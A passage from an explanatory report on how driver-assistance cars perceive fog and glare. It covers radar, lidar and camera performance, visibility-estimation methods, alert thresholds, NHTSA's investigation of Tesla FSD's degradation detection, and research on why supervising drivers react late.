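Most car radars work at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of roughly 4 millimetres. That is at least a hundred times the diameter of the fog droplets in Panwar and colleagues' range. Particles so much smaller than the wavelength barely disturb the wave, so the signal loss over normal driving distances is negligible. Airborne dust is usually fine enough to have similarly little effect. Sunlight doesn't interfere with radar either, because the receiver detects radio waves.

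Radar also measures speed directly, because the frequency of the echo shifts according to how fast an object is approaching or receding. Radar can therefore track a slowing car in fog without forming an image of it.

Radar's long wavelength lets it penetrate fog but also reduces its angular resolution. An antenna's narrowest possible beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. An antenna 10 centimetres wide gives a beam of about 2 degrees, which spreads to nearly 4 metres at 100 metres, wider than a typical motorway lane. The lidar used by Ikeda and colleagues spaced its rays 0.1 degrees apart horizontally, or about 17 centimetres at the same distance.

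Older car radars also measured height poorly or not at all, so they could not reliably tell a stopped lorry from a metal sign above the road or a drain cover. All three can return strong echoes from straight ahead, and all three approach at the car's own speed. A car that braked for every such echo would keep braking for harmless objects. Designers have therefore often made the software ignore echoes from stationary objects unless the radar had already tracked the object while it was moving, or a camera confirmed it.

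An older radar might have detected the 4Runner near Rimrock, but the software might still have discarded the echo because the vehicle was stationary. The train in Ohio was moving across the road. Radar measures only the part of an object's motion that is directly towards or away from it, so a train crossing at right angles would have looked much like a stationary wall.

Newer imaging radars use more antenna channels to narrow the beam. Engineers often call them 4D radars because they measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. They can separate a lorry from an overhead sign more reliably, though their picture is still coarser than a lidar's.

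### Measured performance in fog

Researchers have had trouble measuring these effects fairly because they can't control the density of natural fog. Panwar and colleagues describe some earlier attempts. Foggy Cityscapes, from 2018, added artificial fog to ordinary street images, with visibility distances of about 600, 300 and 150 metres, and included only 101 real foggy photographs for testing. *Seeing Through Fog*, from 2020, used camera, lidar and radar data from about 10,000 kilometres of real driving, but the fog densities were not calibrated.

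*FogDrive*, by contrast, uses only simulated scenes, but it shows each one in clear air and at three known fog densities, with the same cars in the same places. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as more vehicles are found and falls with false detections. A detection counts as correct if its box sufficiently overlaps the true one.

| Sensors and training | What the software had to locate | 165 m visibility | 100 m visibility | 50 m visibility |
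|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, trained in clear air | Vehicles in the image | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Camera, trained at the same fog density | Vehicles in the image | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Lidar, trained on all three densities | Vehicles in 3D, within 40 m | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Camera and lidar, trained on all three densities | Vehicles in 3D, within 40 m | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Camera and lidar, separate radar experiment | Vehicles in 3D | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
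| Camera, lidar and radar, same experiment | Vehicles in 3D | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The camera and lidar scores aren't comparable because the camera test included vehicles up to 100 metres away, while the lidar test included only those within 40 metres.

The camera software's score fell from 0.69 in clear air to 0.27 in the densest fog, mostly because it missed vehicles. The share of vehicles it found dropped from 62 to 25 percent, while the share of its detections that were correct fell less, from 81 to 69 percent. A driving system can mistake a few correct detections for light traffic, so it can fail without signaling a problem.

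Training the software on foggy images recovered most of the loss, and when visibility was 100 metres the score was slightly higher than in clear air. Panwar and colleagues think the fog simplified the task by hiding distracting backgrounds while leaving the labelled vehicles visible. Cleaning the images first with haze-removal software recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Such software can only strengthen whatever faint traces of a car are already in the image.

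This is encouraging for camera-based systems, but the same simulator produced the fog for both training and testing. Real cameras have to work in uneven fog, with wet lenses and headlight glare, so any such result needs to be checked on a road.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used real-road recordings from the K-Radar dataset. In its fog scenes, a method combining a camera with a 4D radar scored 66.3 out of 100 for locating cars on a map of the road. Adding lidar raised the score to 87.1, and a method using only lidar and radar scored 89.7. So lidar was still very useful even though fog weakens it, at least within the 72 metres ahead that the test covered.

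The camera-and-radar method scored 39.9 in normal weather, well below its score in fog. The foggy recordings probably contained easier scenes, since fog is very unlikely to have improved the method's view. Scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing methods in the same weather.

Accuracy also drops with distance. *ATN3D* (2026) tested in heavy fog two systems that combine lidar and radar, and their average precision fell by 26 and 28 percent between short and long range. In a simulation with its fog setting at 50 percent, *Hybrid Human-Machine Perception via Adaptive LiDAR for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) found that lidar first detected an approaching vehicle 3.5 to 4.5 seconds before it arrived. Lidars that adapted their range to where the driver was looking detected it about a second earlier than a standard one.

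None of these studies gives a single detection range for each sensor in the same real fog. They used different densities, distances and definitions of success, and none of them tested FSD.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla's cars once used both cameras and a forward radar. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, Tesla removed the radar in May 2021, and some of its engineers had reportedly warned chief executive Elon Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. NHTSA dates the start of the transition to mid-2021, when Tesla also introduced its degradation detection software.

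Musk argued that a second sensor can make a system worse. If the radar detects something ahead and the camera does not, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on. A coarse radar often reacts to bridges and signs, so relying on it causes unnecessary braking, but the system gains little from the radar if the software discounts its readings. Musk told Electrek's editor in private messages that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar.

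Park and colleagues found that adding a camera can make a lidar-and-radar system perform worse when snow, rain or fog has blocked the camera completely. In their tests, the blocked camera lowered one system's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and another's from 38.8 to 25.4, because the software treated the blocked image as if it contained useful information.

But in that experiment, it was the camera that lowered the scores. When Park and colleagues trained the software to estimate which parts of the image were reliable, the scores returned to 59.0 and 38.4, almost the same as without a camera. This suggests that when sensors conflict, the problem is largely knowing which one to trust. In fog there is a good physical reason to trust the radar more, at least about whether something is there and how fast it is approaching.

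Radar's measured benefit in *FogDrive* was small, about one point out of 100, and didn't grow as the fog thickened. This is weak evidence for or against radar. The simulated radar was handicapped because it faced only forwards and lacked information on how strongly objects reflect. The simulation also left it completely unaffected by fog, and the system already had lidar, which a Tesla doesn't.

The better argument for radar is that its weaknesses differ from a camera's. Fog and glare can blind every camera facing the same way at once, so adding more cameras gives little protection, while a radar keeps working. NHTSA found that in some crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar is good at detecting vehicles ahead if they are moving, but NHTSA hasn't said whether these were, so nobody outside the investigation can estimate how many of the crashes radar would have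 prevented.

Musk accepted part of this case. He told Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's choice, that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. The editor pointed him to high-resolution models already available and got no reply on that point. Musk was objecting to the radar of the time. Imaging radars have since become common, so his objection is now a much weaker reason to leave radar out of a car.

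Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed "direct photon-counting", a change in how it uses its cameras that is meant to address glare. NHTSA summarises this as a claim to eliminate the degradation that glare causes. By March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In July, NHTSA asked for a technical description, test results in reduced visibility, and an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

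The name may mean that the software reads the raw values from the camera sensor before a processor converts them into an ordinary picture. That could help considerably, because the conversion can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. Reading raw values couldn't recover detail from a pixel that had already reached its maximum, or stop sunlight from scattering in the lens and on the windscreen. In fog, more precise values would make faint contrast easier to use, but they wouldn't restore light that the droplets had scattered away. A claim to have eliminated the problem therefore needs supporting test results.

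NHTSA has also requested messages, test records and safety assessments related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency wrote that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents aren't public, and its title alone doesn't show what Tesla found.

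Other requests in the same letter could do more to settle the dispute. NHTSA asked for the greatest distances at which FSD's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for any tests in reduced visibility that Tesla ran before or after it switched to cameras alone. If Tesla has those records, they could show how its system performed in fog with and without radar.

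## How a car detects that it cannot see, and when it warns

A car that cannot see well in fog can still give its driver a fair chance to take over if it detects the problem and warns early enough. This is the purpose of degradation detection, the part of FSD that NHTSA is now examining.

### From a poor image to an alert

To detect a degraded view, the software uses information about the picture, such as its contrast, or about the camera, such as its exposure setting. From this it produces an estimate, which may be a visibility distance in metres or a score from 0 to 1 for how far the view has deteriorated. If the estimate stays on the wrong side of a threshold for long enough, the car displays a message, sounds a chime, slows down or disengages the automation. Designers can set a different threshold for each response.

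A fault at any stage can leave the driver without a useful warning, and each kind of fault needs a different repair. The software may detect nothing unusual in the image, the designers may have set the threshold too high, or the alert may appear on a screen the driver isn't looking at.

The detector waits before issuing an alert because a bridge's shadow or a flash of reflected sunlight can spoil a few frames without endangering anyone. But at 65 mph (105 km/h), a car travels 58 metres during a two-second wait. It would cross a dust cloud 50 metres thick in 1.7 seconds, so the detector would not issue an alert even if the dust blocked the camera's view the whole way through.

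In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for timings that start when the fog or glare comes into view, so they include the time FSD takes to recognise it. If FSD's response varies with severity, the agency wants separate figures for each level. In an invented example, recognition takes three seconds, the alert follows one second later and FSD disengages two seconds after that. At 65 mph, the car would travel 116 metres before the alert and 174 metres before disengagement. It would travel less far if it started slowing once it recognised the fog. NHTSA also asks whether FSD brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement.

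### Estimating visibility from the picture

Software can use Koschmieder's law in reverse to calculate how dense the fog is. It measures the contrast of one object, such as a road marking, at two moments as the car approaches:

β = ln(C₂/C₁) / (d₁ − d₂)

Here C₁ is the contrast at the greater distance d₁, and C₂ is the contrast at the shorter distance d₂. The calculation uses only the difference between the distances, which the car can work out from its own speed. If a marking's contrast rises from 0.10 to 0.33 while the car drives 40 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre and the visibility distance is about 100 metres. However, the software must first detect the marking from far away, which becomes harder as the fog thickens.

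In 2006, Nicolas Hautière and colleagues published a method for estimating the density of fog from a single daytime image. In fog, the road looks dark near the car and fades into bright grey towards the horizon. From the bottom of the image to the top, the brightness changes slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The method calculates the fog's density from the position of the row where the brightness changes fastest.

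On a flat road, a point at distance d appears u = Hf/d pixels below the horizon, where H is the camera's height and f is its focal length in pixels. Putting this distance into the airlight formula gives the road's brightness at each row:

L(u) = A − (A − R)·exp(−βHf/u)

R is the road's brightness from close up, and A is again the brightness of the sky at the horizon. The curve is steepest where its second derivative is zero, at u = βHf/2. That row shows the road at a distance of 2/β. The visibility distance is about 3/β, or one and a half times as far.

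The method is more precise in dense fog. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the steepest row lies about 39 pixels below the horizon when the visibility distance is 50 metres, but only about 10 pixels below when it is 200 metres. If the software misplaces the horizon by two pixels, it will estimate a visibility distance of 48 to 53 metres in the denser fog and 166 to 252 metres in the thinner fog. A tilt of about a tenth of a degree shifts the horizon by two pixels, and a car can easily tilt that much when it brakes or crosses a bump.

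Both calculations assume uniform fog and steady light. They describe the air between the car and the road it can see, so they may give no warning of a thick patch of fog in the next dip in the road. Hautière's method also needs daylight and an open stretch of road. Neither method is designed for glare, which doesn't follow Koschmieder's law.

Designers can instead train a neural network on images that people or other software have labelled as clear, foggy, dusty or showing glare. The network doesn't need a visible horizon or a formula for each condition, but it may do badly in conditions that are rare in its training images. Tesla's detectors appear to work this way. NHTSA refers to two, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how many images Tesla used to train and test each, and how many of those represent fog, glare or airborne dust. If only a few hundred images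 in a million showed dust, a detector could miss all of them and still have excellent overall accuracy.

NHTSA also asks what Tesla means by "regressions", a term Tesla often uses as a metric in its internal documents. In software testing, a regression is usually something that worked before an update and no longer does. A new version of a detector could perform better on average but worse in dust.

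### Checking the camera

Dirt on a lens stays in the same place in the picture while the scene moves past, so software can look for patches that don't change as the car drives. However, a patch of plain sky may hardly change either. Condensation blurs sharp edges in the picture, but an empty road under grey cloud has few sharp edges to begin with.

To detect glare, the software can count the pixels that have reached their maximum value, but their position matters more than their number. A low sun above the road may saturate a small part of the image containing the lane ahead, while a sunlit white building beside the road may saturate more pixels and hide nothing important. A faint veil of scattered light may not saturate any pixels, but it brightens the darkest parts of the picture, such as the shadows under cars, so a lack of near-black pixels is a useful warning sign in daylight.

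The car can also monitor the camera itself by checking its temperature, its exposure setting or whether it has dropped any frames. These checks help find a broken camera, but a working camera in thick fog will pass most of them.

Electrek claims that condensation sometimes forms between the lens and outer cover of Tesla's cameras without the software detecting it, and that FSD then keeps driving with impaired vision. It gives no figures or test results, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. In its December 2024 release notes for FSD version 13.2.1, Tesla listed improvements to camera cleaning and the handling of blocked cameras. NHTSA has asked for details.

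A car with radar can also use it to check whether its cameras are missing things. If the radar tracks a vehicle ahead and the camera software detects an empty lane, one of them is wrong, and in fog or glare it is more likely to be the camera. FSD can compare its cameras with one another, but fog will affect all of them at once. NHTSA has asked Tesla to describe the role of cameras and other sensors in the detection strategy of every version of FSD since 2020, because the choice of sensors affects how well the system can detect reduced visibility.

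### How a system can be confident and blind

Object-detection software usually gives a confidence score to each object it reports. The average score can be a poor indicator of fog, even if confidence drops as the view gets worse, because a car that the software fails to detect has no score and so can't lower the average.

Suppose the software reports three cars in clear air with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, the last for the most distant car. The average is 0.80. Fog then hides the distant car and makes the other two harder to see, lowering their scores to 0.92 and 0.80. The average rises to 0.86. These numbers are invented, but average confidence can rise this way whenever fog removes the most doubtful detections first.

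In simulated fog tests by Panwar and colleagues, camera software made 62 correct detections and about 15 false ones for every 100 vehicles present in clear air, compared with 25 correct and about 11 false in the densest fog. The software missed 37 more vehicles per 100 in the fog but made fewer false detections, so a monitor that looked only for suspicious detections would have had less to find there than in clear air.

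Most detectors also generate many weak candidates and discard those below a minimum score. The discarded candidates may include a car in fog, but they also include road signs, bushes and patches of shadow. Lowering the minimum score would recover some hidden cars but also add many false detections.

A better check is to estimate how far away the software could detect a car if one were there. The software can base this estimate on a visibility distance or on the farthest point at which it still detects lane markings. It can then treat the road beyond that distance as unknown instead of empty.

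When a vehicle that the software is tracking vanishes from the middle of a lane, that is also a sign that something is wrong with the view. The sign is imperfect, because tracking software also loses cars when they turn off or pass behind a lorry. NHTSA found additional crashes in which FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This sign would have been available only in crashes where FSD had been tracking the vehicle, and so had recorded its position and speed. NHTSA hasn't said how many crashes there were of each kind, which would affect how much a software update could achieve without new sensors.

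### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts if the danger is rare. In an invented example, poor visibility makes 1 minute of driving in 1,000 hazardous. The detector issues an alert in 95 percent of the hazardous minutes and in 2 percent of the safe ones.

In 100,000 minutes of driving, 100 are hazardous, and the detector catches 95 of them. Of the other 99,900 minutes, 2 percent produce a false alert, which is 1,998 alerts. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

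95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5 percent

A driver with this car would get a false alert about once every 50 minutes of driving and a real one about once every 17 and a half hours. Even if the detector caught every hazardous minute, only 4.8 percent of its alerts would be real. To make half the alerts real, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to just under 0.1 percent.

Raising the detector's threshold is the usual way to reduce false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more real hazards. The table compares three invented settings over the same 100,000 minutes.

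| Threshold | Hazardous minutes caught | Hazardous minutes missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 1.9 percent |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5 percent |
| High | 70 | 30 | 200 | 26 percent |

The high threshold would make the car far more pleasant to drive, but the car would not alert the driver in 30 of the 100 hazardous minutes, compared with 5 at the medium setting.

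These figures also show why a detector's laboratory results can be misleading. If half the images in a test show poor visibility, and a detector catches 95 percent of them with 2 percent false alarms, 98 percent of its alerts will be correct, compared with 4.5 percent on the road in the example. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the thresholds of both its detectors and for the number of correct alerts, false alerts, missed cases and cases where the detector correctly gave no alert. The agency can calculate the detectors' error rates from those four counts, but to work out what share of alerts are correct, it would also need to know how common poor visibility is in ordinary driving.

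Designers can improve these odds by using other information. A car can calculate where the sun is from the time, its position and its heading, and it can download a fog warning. On a morning when 1 minute in 10 is hazardous, 84 percent of the alerts from the medium setting would be real. The detector could use a low threshold on such mornings and a higher one on clear afternoons.

Drivers, however, may judge an alert by what happens next. If a car correctly warns of fog but the road turns out to be empty, the alert seems unnecessary to the driver. Most correct alerts will end this way, because most foggy stretches have no stopped traffic in them.

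### The pressure towards softer alerts

Designers who can't eliminate false alerts can make them less disruptive by using a mild response when the evidence is weak and keeping stronger ones for clear danger. A yellow message draws a glance and a chime interrupts a conversation, but sudden braking may cause a crash if another car is following closely. The stronger response must still come in time, and in fog the first clear evidence of danger may be a stationary car that is already too close to avoid.

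Regulators can also investigate a carmaker when its cars slow down for no good reason. In 2022 NHTSA opened a separate investigation, not about visibility, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the investigation on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

On the same day, NHTSA asked Tesla about the opposite error, false detections in reduced visibility and the braking or slowing they cause. It wanted details of every change Tesla had made since April 2023 to reduce them, and of any trade-offs, such as more missed detections. The question shows that NHTSA considers it possible that Tesla accepted more missed hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms, but it doesn't establish that Tesla did so.

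The one known change towards softer alerts came in 2024, when Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Electrek (2026) describes this as softening a warning that FSD can't see. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether it studied the effect on safety and on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to step in.

Reasonable arguments support the change. In cars, red usually means the driver should act now, and yellow means caution. If the alert often appeared in light mist that FSD could handle, red would have overstated the danger, and drivers who heard frequent chimes might have learned to ignore a sound they needed to obey in other situations. The alert does seem to appear fairly often. A writer at Electrek says that FSD has usually warned him of degraded performance when he drove in fog.

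A driver who is not looking at the screen can hear a chime but will miss a silent message. This is a particular problem at Level 2, because a driver who is supervising properly is watching the road. Missing the message may not matter in clear air ahead of a fog bank, since an attentive driver can see the fog. It matters more in glare or thin haze, where the view through the windscreen may seem adequate and the alert may be the only sign that the cameras are impaired.

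The month of the change isn't public, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell which of the 2024 crashes happened before it. Tesla's reasons for the change aren't public either, and no one has published a comparison of how drivers responded to the two versions. The change deserves the scrutiny it's getting, but there is no evidence yet that it contributed to a crash.

NHTSA also asks Tesla to sort the visibility alerts before each crash into visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and alerts that the driver never receives. The last category could show whether the detector or the warning failed. If a car recorded an internal alert well before impact but displayed nothing, its detector worked and Tesla's choice of when to warn was at fault. If it recorded no alert, the detector missed the loss of visibility. In its first letter, in November 2024, NHTSA had asked what triggers each warning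 and how the warning conveys the system's confidence in its ability to drive.

### What NHTSA found in Tesla's system

NHTSA opened the investigation, a preliminary evaluation numbered PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It first described the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's engineering controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed the description to a failure of degradation detection "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

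Under the earlier wording, FSD could be at fault simply for driving badly in fog, but the newer wording focuses mainly on whether it detected the problem and warned the driver in time. This fits Level 2, where the driver has to handle whatever the system can't. Tesla could therefore, in principle, resolve the alleged defect with better warnings, without improving how well FSD sees in fog.

The 2021 detector reached new and existing cars as a software update. Tesla started work on a new version on 28 June 2024, which according to NHTSA was the day after Tesla reported the fatal Arizona crash to the agency. The two events are probably connected, because NHTSA says it reviewed updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes.

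Tesla's analysis then found that the update, if the cars had had it, "may have affected" three of the nine incidents. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* stated more definitely that the update would have affected only three. "Affected" could mean anything from preventing a crash to displaying an alert half a second sooner.

Even on the most generous reading of Tesla's own analysis, the update would not have changed six of the incidents. NHTSA doesn't explain why. The new detector might still have missed the poor visibility in those cases or detected it too late, or the cars might not have recorded enough data for Tesla to tell.

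NHTSA found that alerts were absent or came only immediately before the crash. These are different faults. A detector that never recognises fog needs better input or training, but one that recognises it a second before impact might need only a lower threshold or a shorter wait before warning. NHTSA has not published a breakdown by crash or said how many seconds "immediately before" means.

NHTSA moved the case to its next stage, an engineering analysis numbered EA26002, on 18 March 2026. In the opening summary, it extended its concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", but said it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. So the evidence is much stronger against the original version than against the updated one, where it may rest partly on Tesla's estimate of three in nine.

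If any car in the six later incidents that NHTSA is reviewing had the new detector and still gave no timely alert, that would be direct evidence that the update falls short. NHTSA has asked whether each car in the nine crashes already counted had the Vision Failsafe Ranker installed, but it hasn't said whether the Ranker is the update that Tesla began in June 2024.

NHTSA has not found that FSD is defective. It writes of an "alleged defect" and says that the available data "raise concerns". Its findings about late or missing alerts apply to particular crashes. To order a recall, it would have to determine that the system has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It has asked Tesla whether the company intends to file a recall for each relevant software change and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds.

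### Tesla's replies and the state of the investigation

Tesla has answered many of NHTSA's questions, but little of what it said is public. It requested confidentiality for only parts of its first answers, but for all of its later reply to a follow-up email about a second set of questions. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that this reply has no public version.

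Tesla's position is therefore known mostly from the agency's summaries, which contain no direct response from Tesla to the finding that alerts came too late.

On 5 August 2026, a week before its answers to the July letter were due, Tesla asked for more time on 8 of the 24 questions. NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight from 12 August to 23 September. They cover:

- photon counting
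- the "Radar Saves Us" document
- the meaning of "regressions" and tests from before and after the switch to cameras alone
- details of each crash
- Tesla's tests and assessments of the alleged defect
- changes to the software
- the list of driver alerts and their thresholds
- efforts to reduce false detections

Each time, Tesla gave essentially the same explanation, that it would need longer than the original deadline allowed to find and compile the material. Requests for extensions are common in large investigations, and NHTSA granted this one in full.

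The deadline stayed at 12 August for three of the most important questions here, about the timing intervals, the reasons for the change to the "FSD Degraded" alert and the error counts for the two detectors. Tesla can ask for confidential treatment of these answers too, so the public may never see the figures even if NHTSA has them.

The investigation was still an engineering analysis in mid-October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, whose timeline lists no later step. An engineering analysis can end with a recall or with NHTSA closing the case. If Tesla recalls the cars, it will probably send them another software update. As Digital Trends points out about the earlier Autopilot recall, a high completion rate shows that the cars received the fix, but not that the fix worked.

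## Why supervising drivers are often not ready

If a car can't detect the road in fog and gives no warning, the driver is the only safeguard left. Even a prompt warning helps only if the driver is paying enough attention to the traffic to respond. Decades before anyone sold a partially automated car, psychologists doubted that people could supervise machines this way.

### Bainbridge's argument from the control room

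*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where automatic controls run a process while a human operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the hardest tasks. Bainbridge argued that automation also makes people worse at those tasks.

Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, so an industrial plant needs an automatic alarm. But someone has to notice if the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen the system run well for a long time probably won't. Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without practice, especially the sense of when to act and how strongly, and because the operator lacks an up-to-date mental picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators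 might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build up that picture.

Parts of this argument apply only weakly to driving. Most owners of Level 2 cars still do some of their own driving, so their skills have less chance to fade. They can also see the traffic through the windscreen, whereas a plant operator has to work out the state of the process from instruments. But supervising a car takes different knowledge from driving one. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reading of Bainbridge, points out that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what to look for. An experienced driver may be used to driving in fog but not know how a camera-based system behaves in it.

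Bainbridge's argument still applies to Level 2 drivers, even though they must keep watching, because the operators she described had the same duty. A classic way to enforce it was to make them copy readings into a log, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver can face the road without noticing what is happening on it.

Her other points also apply to fog. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A car that stays in its lane while its cameras lose the road ahead hides the problem from the driver. For failures that unfold within seconds and without earlier signs, she wanted a reliable automatic response instead of reliance on the operator. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.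 Fog usually gives some earlier sign, but it only helps a driver who is looking out for it.

### How quickly attention fades

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from vigilance research, including Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s. Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more as the session went on.

A driver usually has more to respond to than someone watching a dial. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested Level 2 systems in heavy traffic and recorded a notable event every 9.1 minutes on average, most often a poor response to another car cutting in. Drivers had to intervene in 85 percent of these events, or about once every 11 minutes. That should be enough to keep most people alert, but on an empty road at dawn, when fog is common, a driver may go much longer without having to do anything.

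Results from simulator studies are mixed. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites three that found no major difference in hazard perception between manual and Level 2 driving. In one, by Greenlee and colleagues, drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall performance was similar, but it declined more under Level 2, and those drivers increasingly mistook harmless events for hazards. A shorter experiment could easily have missed these changes.

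Drivers also change where they look. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites studies in which drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems spread their gaze more widely and looked less at the centre of the road. This could help them notice a pedestrian at the roadside, but it is less useful when the danger is a stationary lorry straight ahead in fog.

### How trips without failure build trust

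Drivers learn what a system can do mainly from their own trips, most of which are in clear air. Even a foggy trip teaches them little if the road is empty, because there are no obstacles for the system to miss or detect too late.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system misses half of all stationary vehicles in fog, and that a driver comes up behind one on 1 foggy trip in 200. The chance of a miss on any foggy trip is then 1 in 400. After 50 foggy trips, 88 percent of drivers would never have experienced a miss, so their own experience would give them good reason to trust the system.

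In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people drive the same 25-minute simulated commute five times over about two weeks to measure how trust develops. For 22 of them, the system worked flawlessly until near the end of the last drive. Their trust in it was higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first, a large and statistically significant difference. Yet they looked away from the road about 20 percent of the time throughout. Their individual glances away seemed to get longer over the first four drives, but the researchers didn't test that change statistically. The car also warned drivers who looked away too long, which may have limited their total time looking away.

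On every drive, the other 23 drivers encountered five situations the system couldn't handle, such as heavy rain or a difficult junction, and each time the car prompted them to take over. Their trust averaged 3.21 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.54 in the first group. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing a system's limits keeps trust realistic. That is plausible, but these 23 drivers already trusted the system less before their first drive, so experiencing its limits can't explain the whole difference.

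AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023) followed new users of Level 2 cars and found that they did more things unrelated to driving as they gained experience. To the researchers' surprise, trust in the automation didn't appear to influence how attentive these drivers were. They may get used to looking away when nothing bad happens. They were also less likely to report using the automation where driving was riskier. If that extends to fog, some of the least attentive users will switch the system off before they need to take over.

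### What drivers believe the car can see

Drivers who can see an obstacle tend to assume that the car has detected it too. Craig Doty seems to have assumed this about the train in Ohio. Smooth steering can encourage the same mistake, because it seems to show that the system is detecting the whole road.

Drivers worry about automation, but perhaps about the wrong problem. In the survey series *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026), malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation. A driver who expects a malfunction may look for a warning light or a sudden swerve, but a working camera pointed at fog produces neither.

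Drivers can also be wrong about which functions are on (mode confusion). NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the analysis behind its closed Autopilot investigation, counts 111 crashes in which the driver seems to have cancelled the automatic steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car held its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 crashes NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. A driver who grabs the wheel in sudden fog could make the same mistake, although NHTSA doesn't say whether any of these crashes happened in poor visibility.

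### What the hands tell a driver

In manual driving, drivers steer by what they see, and the car's response shows them at once whether the last movement was right. Researchers call this link between seeing and moving perceptual-motor coupling. Under Level 2 automation, drivers still see the road but no longer have to turn what they see into movement.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect on 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove through a town both manually and with a hands-off Level 2 system, by day and after dark. The table shows when they first braked or steered, relative to the moment a possible hazard became a real one.

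| Hazard | Manual driving | Level 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At the town's speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h), a car covers about 13 metres in a second. The drivers had looked at these hazards equally early in both modes, so the delay came between seeing the hazard and acting on it. Excessive trust probably doesn't explain the delay, because the researchers had told the drivers that the system couldn't respond to any hazard.

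Some of the delay may have come from the instruction to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave participants a reason to wait until they were sure. Manual drivers also steer all the time, so some of their ordinary corrections may have counted as early reactions. The experiment didn't include fog, and darkness didn't significantly change when people reacted.

Keeping a hand on the wheel may leave drivers somewhat readier to take over. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers responded faster to failures that came without a warning when they used a hands-on Level 2 system than when they used a hands-off one.

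Autopilot discouraged drivers from steering. NHTSA found that it resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off if the driver persisted, while the other makers' systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reports that owners used to systems that switch off are less willing to steer or hold the wheel in tricky situations (*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, 2024). The finding comes from an online survey of 1,260 owners, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*, so it reflects what owners say about themselves.

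### What drivers do on real roads

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed field evidence, from a study in Boston. The researchers lent Volvos to 29 people for four weeks each and filmed them on highways. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table gives the percentage of driving time each group spent on activities needing both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

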